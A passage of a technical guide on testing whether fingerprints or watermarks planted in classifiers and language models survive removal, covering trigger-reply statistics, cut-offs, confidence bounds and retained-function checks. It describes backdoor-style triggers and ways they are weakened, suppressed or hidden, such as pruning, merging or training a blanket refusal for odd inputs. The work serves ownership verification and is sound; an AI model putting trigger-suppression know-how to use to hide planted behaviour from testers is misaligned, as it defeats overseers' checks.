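
(b − a) / b

where a is the number of sentences whose classification changes when the trigger replaces the common word, and b is the number classified differently with the trigger and with the control. With a = 4 and b = 40, the score is 90%. After a complete removal, the trigger should behave much like its control, so a rises, b shrinks and the score can fall below zero. When b is zero, Cheng and colleagues set the score to zero. A classifier that gave every sentence the same label would therefore score zero and appear unmarked, although the test had revealed nothing about it. The tester should look at a and b as well as the score.

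For models that write text, Cheng and colleagues measure how similar the two replies are in meaning and count the pair if the similarity exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold in advance, using examples with and without the mark. Models that were never marked still passed on 3.4% of pairs in legal question answering and 21.8% in medical document analysis. A result of 20% would therefore be consistent with full removal in the medical task but not in the legal one.

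Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. *SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the owner a second, secret embedding for every token and trains the model to work with both sets. The owner can then test a model by sending it any question encoded with the secret embeddings. A marked model gives a sensible reply, whereas an unmarked model should not. The test requires an interface that accepts embeddings directly, so a tester who can send only text can't use it to check for the mark.

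Song and colleagues check for the watermark in two ways. In the fixed check, they send private questions about the model's watermark and look for a special marker anywhere in the reply. In the semantic check, they send ordinary tasks in both normal and privately encoded versions and test whether the model can still do the encoded ones. The two checks can give different results. After further training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the model passed the fixed check every time but got only 28% of the privately encoded questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A tester using only the semantic check could have wrongly concluded that the watermark was gone.

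For text-generation tasks, the semantic check uses BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two passages. Its scores stay high even for poor replies. When Song and colleagues corrupted 500 of the 4,096 numbers in each private embedding, the score fell only from a little over 88 to about 76 out of 100. The tester needs a control with random embeddings to learn what score to expect when the mark is absent.

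A service that refuses every query would give misleading results for all these marks. A fixed-reply mark would appear to have been removed, while a suppressed-answer mark would appear intact because the stored answers would still be missing. A text-writing model tested for equal treatment would also appear marked, since identical refusals have the same meaning. Testers should count refusals and errors separately and treat a test as inconclusive if they are common.

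### A default protocol

For a mark with fixed replies, a reasonable default is to send each trigger once at temperature 0 and ten times at the service's usual temperature. A tester who controls the settings should add ten replies at temperature 1. The length limit needs to leave room for an opening sentence or two and the whole target. A reply counts as a match if it contains any accepted target, ignoring case and spacing. The tester also records how many replies begin with the target. The tester reads replies that contain only a keyword or a paraphrase, but leaves them out of the main count.

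| Choice | Cost in false alarms | Cost in misses |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 only | Lowest, if unmarked models never rank the target first | Misses a weakened target whenever another reply is likelier |
| Ten sampled replies as well | Gives chance matches more opportunities | Can still miss a target with a low probability |
| Reply begins with target | Few | Misses a target that follows a greeting |
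| Reply contains target | Counts a reply that mentions the target in passing | Misses paraphrases and partial replies |
| Keyword or same meaning | Many, if the target resembles a normal answer | Fewest |
| Long replies | More text in which the target can appear by chance | Fewer, because the target has room to appear |

Sampling several replies per trigger produces more false positives when the target is a common reply. With 100 triggers, ten replies to each and a null rate of 0.000001, an unmarked model has about a 0.1% chance of producing even one target reply. With a more plausible target, such as "Deutsch", and a null rate of 0.014, around 13 of the 100 triggers would produce the target at least once by chance. The tester should therefore compare the counts with those from the never-marked reference model rather than require a count of zero.

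If token probabilities are available, the tester should record the target's probability for every trigger in all the models. These probabilities don't depend on sampling luck, so they can reveal a weakened mark that ten replies would probably not show. For instance, if the target's probability is 0.01, it would be absent from all ten replies about 90% of the time, but 0.01 is still 10,000 times the null rate in the invented case.

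## Deciding from the counts whether the mark is gone

After scoring the replies, the tester has a count, such as six target replies to 30 queries, and must compare it with what a marked and an unmarked model would give. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Sommer and colleagues (2020) built a statistical test for this comparison, designed for people who want a company to delete their data. Each user plants triggers in their data before handing it over, later asks the company to remove the data's influence from its model, and then queries the model to see whether the triggers still work. An owner can use the same test to check for a mark.

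### Choosing a cut-off

The test uses four numbers: the marked rate p, the null rate q, the number of queries n and a cut-off c. The tester counts the target replies, or hits, and concludes that the mark is present if there are c or more. The mathematics assumes that every query has the same chance of a hit, that the outcomes are independent, and that the company can't tell who is asking. The chance of exactly k hits is then

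C(n, k) rᵏ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where r is p for a marked model and q for an unmarked one. To get the false alarm rate, the tester sets r to q and adds up these probabilities for every k from c to n. For the miss rate, the tester sets r to p and adds them up from 0 to c − 1.

Sommer and colleagues illustrate the test with five queries, a q of 0.1 and a p of 0.8. Those values give the following error rates:

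| Hits needed to call the mark present | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Three is a reasonable cut-off here. At four, false alarms almost disappear, but the test misses a quarter of the marks. With p and q fixed, the tester can reduce both errors at once only by sending more queries.

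Usually the tester decides what false alarm rate is tolerable, α, and then takes the lowest cut-off that stays within it. Theorem 1 of the paper puts this choice and the resulting miss rate into one expression:

ρ = 1 − Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ · H[ Σₗ C(n, l) qˡ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˡ ≤ 1 − α ]

Here k runs from 0 to n and l from 0 to k − 1. H equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so it picks out the counts too low to call the mark present. The outer sum is the miss rate, the chance that a marked model produces one of those counts.

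The inner sum in the printed theorem runs to k when it should stop at k − 1, which sets the cut-off one hit too low. In the five-query example with α = 1%, the printed version gives a cut-off of two and a false alarm rate of 8.1%. The corrected version gives a cut-off of three and also reproduces the error rates in the researchers' tables.

The "deletion confidence" ρ is the chance that the test will detect a mark that is still there, which statisticians call the power of the test. The tester can calculate it before sending any queries, so a high ρ is not evidence that the mark has been deleted.

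### How the test performs on intact marks

In the experiments, 5% of users planted triggers. Each overwrote four pixels, spots or words in half of their training samples and relabeled those samples with their own target label. The researchers measured p on users whose data went into training. They measured q on users whose data they had left out or, for the large ImageNet collection, on newly made triggers. They calculated the miss rate for 30 queries and an α of 0.1%.

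The 2020 study covered five data sets. The published version, *Athena* (2022), has six:

| Data set | Classes | p | q | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 95.60% | 10.98% | 3.2 × 10⁻²² |
| FEMNIST (digits grouped by writer) | 10 | 99.98% | 8.48% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 95.67% | 7.75% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 93.87% | 0.08% | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴ |
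| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 95.64% | 26.49% | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20News (newsgroup messages) | 20 | 75.43% | 4.54% | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The null rates are close to random guessing. Even on AG News, where chance hits are common, 30 queries easily separate the two cases.

A dishonest company might keep the data and run a defence that weakens backdoors. The 2020 study tried this on four of its five data sets. The marked rate fell from 95.6% to 66.6% on EMNIST and from 95.7% to 75.9% on CIFAR-10. This made little practical difference, because the miss rate on CIFAR-10 was still only about one in seven million. The most effective of the three defences in *Athena* reduced p on CIFAR-10 to 59.4%, which raised the miss rate to about one in 3,600.

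### Weakened marks

These results come from comparing marks that still mostly work with triggers the model never learned, but a removal attempt may weaken a mark without erasing it. If the tester measures p before the attempt and uses it to calculate the miss rate afterwards, that miss rate applies only to a mark the attempt didn't affect.

In one experiment, *Athena* discarded part of the marked training samples, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on the rest, and recalculated the miss rate for 30 queries.

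| Marked samples discarded | p | q | Miss rate at α = 0.1% | Miss rate at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.67% | 7.75% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻³² |
| 50% | 80.55% | 7.81% | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 70% | 25.15% | 9.41% | 79.8% | 19.7% |
| 90% | 10.12% | 9.83% | 99.9% | 92.3% |

With 70% of the samples gone, the triggers still worked more than twice as often as expected by chance, but the test would fail to detect the mark four times out of five. At a false-alarm rate (α) of 0.1%, the cut-off is ten hits, and a model with a hit rate (p) of 25% averages only seven or eight. Tolerating more false alarms lowers the cut-off to six hits. The tester could instead keep α at 0.1% and send roughly 120 queries, which would reduce the miss rate to about 5%.

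Language-model marks have the same problem, although their null rates are much lower. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) plant ten triggers and use a cryptographic hash to assign each one a reply from a list of 256. They call a model marked if at least two replies match. They assume a p of 90% and a q of 0.1%, which give a false alarm rate of about 0.0045% and a miss rate of about one in 100 million. If a treatment cut p to 20%, the same ten queries would miss the mark 38% of the time. The miss rate would be 74% at a p of 10% and 91% at 5%.

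The tester should choose the smallest remaining rate worth detecting and calculate the power for that rate. When the measurements are rough, *Athena* recommends using a low estimate of p and a high estimate of q, so that the calculated power is a lower bound. This accounts for measurement error but not for a fall in p after the measurement.

Russinovich and colleagues also track the mark's gradual decline by reporting how many trials a verifier would need for a 99% chance of getting two different matching replies. They treat a model that needs more than 1,000 trials as effectively unmarked.

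### What zero hits prove

When chance hits are extremely rare, the tester can set the cut-off at one hit. With a null rate of one in a million, a single hit in 100 queries is strong evidence that the mark survives. This cut-off is less reliable with a null rate of one in a thousand, since 59 queries would produce a false alarm 5.7% of the time.

The more common question is what to conclude from no hits at all. If each reply has a probability r of being a hit, the chance of none in n independent replies is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the 95% upper bound on the remaining rate:

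r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time.

| Queries, all without a hit | 95% upper bound on the remaining rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The table also shows how many queries to plan for. A tester needs 59 queries for a 95% chance of catching a mark that still triggers 5% of the time, and 299 for one that triggers 1% of the time. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of queries.

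Eight triggers are too few to show reliably whether a mark is gone. *The Shape of Ownership* planted an eight-trigger instructional fingerprint in a 3-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned copies on four data sets. The copy trained on Alpaca gave no hits, those trained on Dolly and on French conversations gave one each, and the copy trained on mathematics problems gave two. By the fingerprint's own rule, one hit means the mark survived, so it was gone from the Alpaca copy and present in the other three. But if each trigger still had a one-in-eight chance of working, a copy would give no hits 34% of the time, so the four results are compatible with the mark having survived equally in every copy.

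The verdict also depends on which rule the tester applies. If the cut-off were two hits, as it is for Russinovich and colleagues, only the mathematics copy would count as marked. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in data deletion, where a model can pass one verification criterion and fail another. Readers can apply a different rule if the report gives the number of hits and queries.

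The Clopper–Pearson bound generalizes this bound to cases with some hits. It is the hit rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer hits in n queries is exactly 5%. One hit in eight queries gives an upper bound of 47%, and two hits give 60%.

Classifiers need this version because an unmarked classifier also produces hits. Suppose a treated CIFAR-10 classifier assigns the target label to seven of 100 images carrying a trigger. That is slightly below the null rate of 7.75%, so nothing suggests that the mark survives. But the upper bound is 12.7%, so the true rate could still be several percentage points above the null rate. The tester has to decide in advance how large an excess would matter.

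The tester also needs to fix the number of queries in advance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson bounds to sampled replies and finds that they change abruptly as samples accumulate. For example, after 58 queries without a hit, the upper bound is 5.0%, but a hit on the next query raises it to 7.8%. A tester who watches the bound and stops when it looks favorable no longer has the 95% guarantee.

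### When the bound applies

The calculation treats the replies as a random sample from a larger population. This is appropriate, for example, when the tester draws many replies to the same trigger at a temperature above zero. The bound then applies to the chance that the next reply to that trigger, at those settings, will be a hit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses the bound this way on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model seemed to have forgotten at temperature 0, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the rate of correct sampled answers was above 10%.

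In another experiment, Scholten and colleagues sampled 1,024 replies to a single question. If a tester sampled that many replies to a trigger and found no hits, the upper bound on the hit rate would be 0.3%, but only for that trigger and temperature.

The bound also applies when the tester draws triggers at random from a wider family. With a rule-based mark, the tester can generate 100 prompts that satisfy the rule and send each one once. If none triggers the mark, the bound on the average hit rate across the family is 3%. The prompts have to be a fair sample of the inputs the rule covers, and a few written by hand probably aren't.

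The upper bound on FSR does not apply when the tester sends every planted trigger at temperature 0. If a mark has exactly ten triggers and none of them works, FSR at those settings is zero, whereas the bound would only place it below 26%. No triggers remain untested and the replies involve no chance, so sending the same ten again would produce the same replies. The tester may still doubt whether the triggers would work at a higher temperature or under another system prompt, but the bound can't be used to quantify that doubt.

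Sometimes the tester sends only some of the triggers on a fixed list, perhaps to keep the others in reserve. The formula is then too pessimistic, because each trigger sent leaves fewer unsent ones that could still work. If five triggers on a list of 100 still work at temperature 0, a random selection of 45 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whereas the ordinary formula would require 59.

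### Cut-offs borrowed from ownership tests

A cut-off published for ownership claims can be far too high for a removal test. Nasery and colleagues derive a limit on false accusations that holds for any unmarked model. Their owner picks each target reply secretly and at random from k candidate tokens, so an unmarked model can match at most one in k on average. If the owner claims a model only when more than m of M triggers match, the false alarm rate is at most

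exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With 1,024 triggers and three candidates, chance alone would produce about 341 matches. The false alarm rate falls below one in a thousand at a cut-off of 401 matches. Gloaguen and colleagues used the same cut-off in their deployment tests.

An owner needs such a wide margin when testing a stranger's model because its null rate, the rate of chance matches, is unknown. Someone testing a removal can usually measure that rate on the model before it was marked. Here, the unmarked model would produce about 14 chance matches under sampling, and would reach 28 in fewer than one in a thousand tests. A treated model with 100 matches would almost certainly still carry the mark, even though it would be 301 matches short of the ownership cut-off.

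*The Shape of Ownership* has a smaller gap of the same kind. Its mark consists of particular sentence structures in the conclusions of mathematical answers. The researchers asked each of three unmarked models 100 questions and found none of the structures. Because this did not prove that the null rate was zero, they set it at the zero-hit bound of 2.95%. They kept the models' results separate because the null rates might differ. Pooling them into 300 questions without a hit would have lowered the bound to 1%.

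They calculated a cut-off of 22 hits in 100 from that bound, for an α of 0.1%, using Hoeffding's inequality, which is general and simple but cautious. An exact binomial calculation with the same null rate gives a cut-off of ten. A treated model with 15 hits would therefore pass as unmarked under the published cut-off but not under the exact one.

### Related triggers count for less

All these calculations assume that the triggers succeed or fail independently. Triggers that share a target reply, as the hedgehog strings do, probably don't, and triggers with similar wording may not either.

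Suppose 100 triggers fall into ten groups of ten, and all the triggers in a group always behave alike. The tester has in effect made ten observations. With no hits, the upper bound on the share of such groups that still work is 26%, compared with 3% for 100 independent triggers.

Collecting repeated replies to the same prompts can also make a test look more thorough than it is. Suppose a rule-based mark still draws the target every time for a quarter of the possible prompts and never for the rest. A tester who picks ten prompts at random and collects ten replies to each has 100 replies, but still has a 5.6% chance of seeing no hits. With one reply to each of 100 different prompts, that chance would be practically zero. Extra replies to each prompt help to find a trigger that works only occasionally, but they don't make up for prompts the tester never tried.

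Sommer and colleagues found that a few users whose data the model had never seen still got high hit rates. These users would wrongly accuse an honest company. The researchers think that someone else's data contained a similar trigger with the same target label, and that image classifiers respond alike to similar patterns.

Misses were also more common than average rates would predict, because users differed. On CIFAR-10, the calculation from average rates gave a miss rate of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. When the researchers used individual users' rates and required a low estimated miss rate before making an accusation, a single user with 30 queries missed undeleted data 3.8% of the time. Pooling the results of two users reduced this to 0.1%, and pooling three reduced it to below 0.001%.

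An owner can test the marked model after ordinary further training to see whether some triggers tend to fail together. If they do, the safest course is to count each group that fails together as one trigger when calculating the bound. If all the triggers fail together, the mark counts as a single trigger, and the upper bound after no hits is 95%.

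## Checking unrelated inputs for retained function

Replies to triggers don't show how the removal affected the rest of the model. To check that, the tester sends non-trigger inputs to both the model under test and a reference model, and compares the replies. The verdict depends heavily on the inputs, the reference model, and how much loss of function the tester will accept, so the tester should decide all three before seeing any results.

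### Which inputs to use

Testers usually start with standard benchmarks because they take little compute and have known answers. Gloaguen and colleagues used eight of them to check whether their French-language mark had harmed the models. The smallest model's average accuracy was 42% before and after marking, but its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 37% to 31%. Gains on other benchmarks partly hid this drop, so testers should report each benchmark separately.

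Most benchmarks ask for a letter or a short answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that such questions cover only a small part of what people do with models, which includes writing code, holding conversations and summarising documents. Damage can show up in these longer tasks first. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) studied models compressed to run with fewer resources. Their benchmark accuracy had barely changed, but the models whose individual answers had changed most did significantly worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4.

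| Inputs | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Standard benchmarks | Loss of knowledge, reasoning or programming skill |
| Open-ended tasks | Repetition, lost detail, or trouble following a conversation |
| A sample of real requests to the service | Damage to the tasks, languages and formats that its users need |
| Harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | Lost refusals, or new refusals of reasonable requests |
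| Inputs that resemble triggers | A rule for handling odd inputs, or a mark that still responds to variations |
| Ordinary inputs on the mark's subject | Damage concentrated around the mark |

Refusals need their own test because ordinary benchmarks contain few harmful requests. Retraining can weaken a model's refusals without lowering its scores on mathematics or general knowledge.

### Inputs close to the mark

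Suppose a mark uses scrambled strings as triggers, and someone trains the model to answer every scrambled string with "I can't read this." The triggers stop working, and the benchmark scores stay the same because benchmarks contain no scrambled strings. The tester can detect this by sending new scrambled strings that were never triggers. If the treated model refuses them all while the never-marked model offers interpretations, the treated model has learned a rule about odd inputs, and the original link between trigger and reply may still be in the weights.

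Inputs that resemble triggers can also set off a surviving mark. Li and colleagues found that their capitalised English trigger phrases often produced the target reply at the end of other sentences, but did so at most 8% of the time at the start. Phrases with one word swapped for a random one produced it 11% to 26% of the time, depending on the marking method. A tester should therefore search replies to such inputs for the target too.

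The best near-triggers depend on the design of the mark. *DNF* (2026) describes a mark that responds only when an input has both a certain style and a certain content cue, so a tester can send inputs with just one of the two. Random characters are a good choice for the hedgehog fingerprint, since *ImF* (2025) reports that they sometimes set it off, as did some altered triggers containing just two Japanese characters.

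Some marks respond to ordinary prompts. *CTCC* (2025) reports false activation rates of 2.4% for the hedgehog type of fingerprint and up to 10% for the hash-based one by Russinovich and colleagues. Its own mark had no false activations on 5,000 prompts from the Dolly data set. Removing a mark that misfires as often as the first two should improve the model for ordinary users.

Research on machine unlearning suggests that a removal does the most harm to a model's performance on inputs it represents similarly to the removed material. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, made a handwritten-digit classifier forget the digit 9 and compared it with one retrained without any 9s. The classifier lost the most accuracy on the digits it represented most like a 9.

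They also derived the effect for a simple linear model that unlearns a single example. If x_f is the feature vector of the forgotten example and x_q that of a retained one, the extra squared error on the retained example, compared with retraining, is roughly proportional to

⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

The brackets stand for the inner product, which measures how much the two vectors point the same way. An example with half the inner product therefore has about a quarter of the extra error.

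Dolgova and Stich also analysed repairing the damage by training on retained data. In their simplified setting, this can make the model agree again with the retrained one on the examples used for the repair, but not necessarily on new inputs close to the forgotten material. A removal test should therefore use inputs that were not part of the repair.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of damage. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), several methods for making a CIFAR-10 classifier forget one class kept overall accuracy high but noticeably reduced accuracy on the images closest to the forgotten class. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern in language models. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that damage to a language model shrank with distance from the forgotten text but did not disappear, so distant inputs still matter.

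These experiments removed classes or passages of text rather than planted replies, so they are only a guide to where removing a mark might do harm. For the "Deutsch" trigger, the tester could ask about Germany and about other countries' official languages. A French-language mark should be tested with French tasks, which is why Gloaguen and colleagues included a French benchmark. Accuracy on it fell by one to three percentage points when they added the mark. They consider this negligible but acknowledge that the mark may make the model worse for some users.

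### Which model to compare with

The three reference models from the trigger test are useful here too, but each gives a different comparison.

| Reference model | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The marked model just before removal | Whether the removal itself cost any function |
| The original model, before marking | Whether marking and removal together left the model worse |
| The marked model after ordinary further training | Whether the removal cost more than other training of similar length |

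Whether a removal appears to preserve function can depend on whether the treated model is compared with the marked model or the original. When Li and colleagues marked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, its average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks fell from 75.2% to 60.7%. If a removal then left the model at 60.5%, its accuracy would be only 0.2 points below the marked model's but 14.7 points below the original's.

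Someone judging a removal method should use the marked model as the main reference, because the method did not cause any damage the mark had already done. An owner who wants to retire a mark and get the old model back should use the original model from before marking. But if the owner has deliberately improved the model since then, the original is out of date, and the fairest comparison is with an unmarked copy that has had the same improvements.

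The further-trained model helps identify the cause of a loss. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the drop on HumanEval to the general sensitivity of small models to fine-tuning, not to their mark. They could have tested this by giving an unmarked copy the same amount of training. Dolgova and Stich similarly chose a retrained model as their reference because some predictions change even when retraining is perfect.

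### Perplexity, accuracy and agreement

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The tester needs the model's token probabilities, which many services don't provide, but doesn't need questions or model answers.

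Because perplexity is an average, gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. For example, a model that gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each has a perplexity of 2. If a removal changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.3125, perplexity is still 2, although the model is much worse at predicting the second token. Dutta and colleagues saw something similar in compressed models, whose log-probabilities looked like the originals with symmetrical noise added.

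Perplexity can also stay almost the same while the model gets worse at answering questions. When Li and colleagues marked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA, perplexity rose by only 5%, from 11.05 to 11.63, but average question-answering accuracy fell by six points.

A model's measured accuracy depends on the scoring software as well as on its answers. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting final answers from the same replies, and one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A removal that altered only how a model phrases its answers could therefore look like a serious loss of ability. The tester should score both models with the same software and read some of the replies marked wrong.

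Even with reliable scoring, two models can have the same accuracy but give different answers. Dutta and colleagues call an answer that changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a *flip*. They tested six ways of quantizing models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the number of changed answers on multiple-choice questions by 20% to 40%.

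Dutta and colleagues use the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices to explain why so many wrong answers became right, even though a random change to a four-option answer is more likely to spoil it than correct it. The gap tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model compressed to 4 bits, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed but only 5.0% of the right ones. About a third or more of the changed wrong answers should become right, which is enough to keep accuracy roughly level.

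Singh found the same cancellation in 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in half of those at least 7.2% of the answers had flipped. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

Some flips happen even when nobody has changed the model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same 8-billion-parameter model twice at temperature 0, and 1.3% of its answers flipped because of tiny rounding differences. With different serving software or hardware, the share was 2.4% to 2.8%. The tester should therefore run the reference model twice to estimate how many flips rounding alone will cause.

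Researchers disagree about how much flips matter. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model is meant to replace the original, so any difference in behavior counts. Kübler and colleagues reply that a high flip rate is not evidence of harm. Two compressed versions of their model had similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first lost no accuracy and the second lost 0.8 points. For a removal test, it makes sense to judge retained function by the net loss in accuracy and also report the flip rate, since it indicates how many users might notice a change.

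A tester with access to token probabilities can also measure how far apart two models are before any answer flips. The usual measure is KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. On the MMLU exam, Dutta and colleagues found that KL divergence closely tracked the flip rate, but it doesn't convert directly into a number of changed answers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 802 altered models and found that a theoretical limit based on total variation, another distance measure, was several times higher than the number of changes compression caused. If users need exactly the same output, for example because they store and reuse replies, the tester should count the changes directly.

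### Testing whether two services run the same model

Gao and colleagues developed a test of whether two services run the same model. They collect several replies to each prompt from both services and count the positions where each pair of replies has the same token. If the models are the same, replies from different services should match as closely as replies from the same service. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression or a text watermark. In 2024, they used it to find that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models differed from the weights released by Meta.

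Later work has made such tests cheaper and more tolerant of harmless differences. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model alters the output, and reports costing one-thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest black-box method. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for the many legitimate ways of serving the same model. It met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest services tested and could detect when a provider had substituted another model for 10% of requests.

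Requiring a model retrained to remove a mark to behave identically to the marked model on unrelated inputs is too strict. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 programming examples and then asked it to continue unrelated passages from Wikipedia. After 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time. A harmless removal could easily fail such a test. Finding no difference may be more informative. If the triggers have stopped working but a sensitive test finds no difference from the marked model on other inputs, the operator may never have retrained the model, and the mark may only be suppressed.

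### Setting a margin

Finding no statistically significant difference between two accuracies does not show that a model has kept its function, though testers often conclude that it does. If the test is small enough, almost any two models will show no significant difference. In medical statistics, *Establishing Equivalence or Non-Inferiority in Clinical Trials* calls it inadmissible to treat a non-significant result as proof that two treatments are equivalent. Kübler and colleagues likewise warn that a model that barely passes their test for degradation may still be slightly worse.

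The alternative is to decide in advance on the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Suppose both models answer the same n questions. Let b be the number that the reference gets right and the model under test gets wrong, and c the number for which the reverse is true. Then

loss L = (b − c) / n

one-sided 95% limit = L + 1.645 √(((b + c)/n − L²) / n)

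The square root is the standard error of the loss, based on the variance formula that Kübler and colleagues give for paired answers. The model passes if the limit is below the margin.

The table applies a margin of two percentage points to invented results. Every row has the same proportions but a different number of questions. The last column gives the p-value of the exact test that Kübler and colleagues use to look for any loss.

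| Questions | Newly wrong | Newly right | Loss | 95% limit | Within 2-point margin? | p-value for any loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 6 | 1.0 point | 6.9 points | Not shown | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 60 | 1.0 point | 2.9 points | Not shown | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | 350 | 300 | 1.0 point | 1.8 points | Yes | 0.03 |

With 100 questions, the tester finds no statistically significant loss, but the true loss could be almost seven points. With 5,000 questions, the loss is statistically significant, but the model passes because the loss is almost certainly below two points. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, has real examples of differences that are detectable but small enough to accept. Four models performed differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the researchers' margin of ten.

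The model tested on 1,000 questions fails the margin test, but this doesn't prove that it lost more than two points. The results are also compatible with a slight improvement, so the test was too small to tell. Inconclusive results like this are common. Among 309 comparisons of compressed models published by one vendor, Singh found that 17% showed equivalence within two points, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% showed neither.

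A tester can estimate the necessary number of questions in advance. Let d be the expected share of flips, m the margin and δ the true loss that the tester expects, all written as fractions. For an 80% chance of passing,

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) √d / (m − δ))²

With 13% flips and a two-point margin, the test needs about 2,000 questions if the model has no true loss and about 8,000 if the true loss is one point. With a one-point loss, the model would pass the 5,000-question test only about 62% of the time. Singh uses the formula with δ = 0 for tests that must rule out both losses and gains, but the chance of passing is then 60%. The 80% figure is correct for a test that must rule out only losses.

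A harder test can need fewer questions. Singh's table lists 2,164 questions for MMLU but 749 for GPQA, a more difficult science exam, because compression typically flips 14% of answers on MMLU and about 5% on GPQA. Retraining may flip more answers than compression does, so the tester should estimate the flip rate d by comparing the marked model with the further-trained one.

The two-point margin is only an example. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on margins for drug trials requires researchers to justify the margin in each case, because no rule covers every situation. The agency also uses a stricter 97.5% limit, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96. With that limit, the model in the 5,000-question example would be only just inside the margin. Developers of compressed models rarely set any margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and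 none had stated a margin in advance.

A margin that suits general knowledge may be far too large for safety. If the reference model refuses 99% of harmful requests and the treated model refuses 97%, the refusal rate drops by only two percentage points, but the treated model answers three times as many of them.

The tester should also set a separate margin for each kind of input. In the 5,000-question example, the net loss was 50 questions. If all 50 were among 250 questions closely related to the mark, the model lost 20 points on that subject and still passed overall. Requiring the model to pass on every kind of input prevents this. The requirement doesn't make a damaged model more likely to pass, but it gives a sound model more chances to fail, so each kind needs enough questions to keep that risk low.

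## Reading the two results together in published studies

The trigger test and the retained-function test each have two possible outcomes, giving four combinations. Zhang and colleagues produced all four with one marked model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 carrying the instructional (hedgehog) fingerprint. Before any removal attempt, the model's FSR was 100% and its perplexity was 4.80.

| Target replies | Other functions | What the combination supports | Example from the Llama 2 model |
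|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Preserved | The mark is still there | Ordinary fine-tuning: FSR 100%, perplexity 4.51 |
| Continue | Damaged | The attempt harmed the model without removing the mark | Pruning (L2 method): FSR 100%, perplexity 7.65 |
| Stop | Damaged | Undecided: the mark may be gone, or the model may be too damaged to produce the replies | First stage of MEraser: FSR 0%, perplexity 17.33 |
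| Stop | Preserved | The mark may be gone, but other explanations remain | Merging with a mathematics model in equal parts: FSR 0%, perplexity 3.94 |

The result is easy to interpret when the model still gives the target replies. An unmarked language model would almost never produce the hedgehog reply, so even one is strong evidence that the mark survives. Marks often survive ordinary changes to a model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* reports that its marks still worked after quantization, and that most survived fine-tuning on Alpaca and on ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations.

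Some results don't fit any row exactly. Another pruning method stopped one of the Llama 2 model's eight triggers from working and raised perplexity to 8.43. That model belongs in the second row because seven working triggers are far more than chance would produce.

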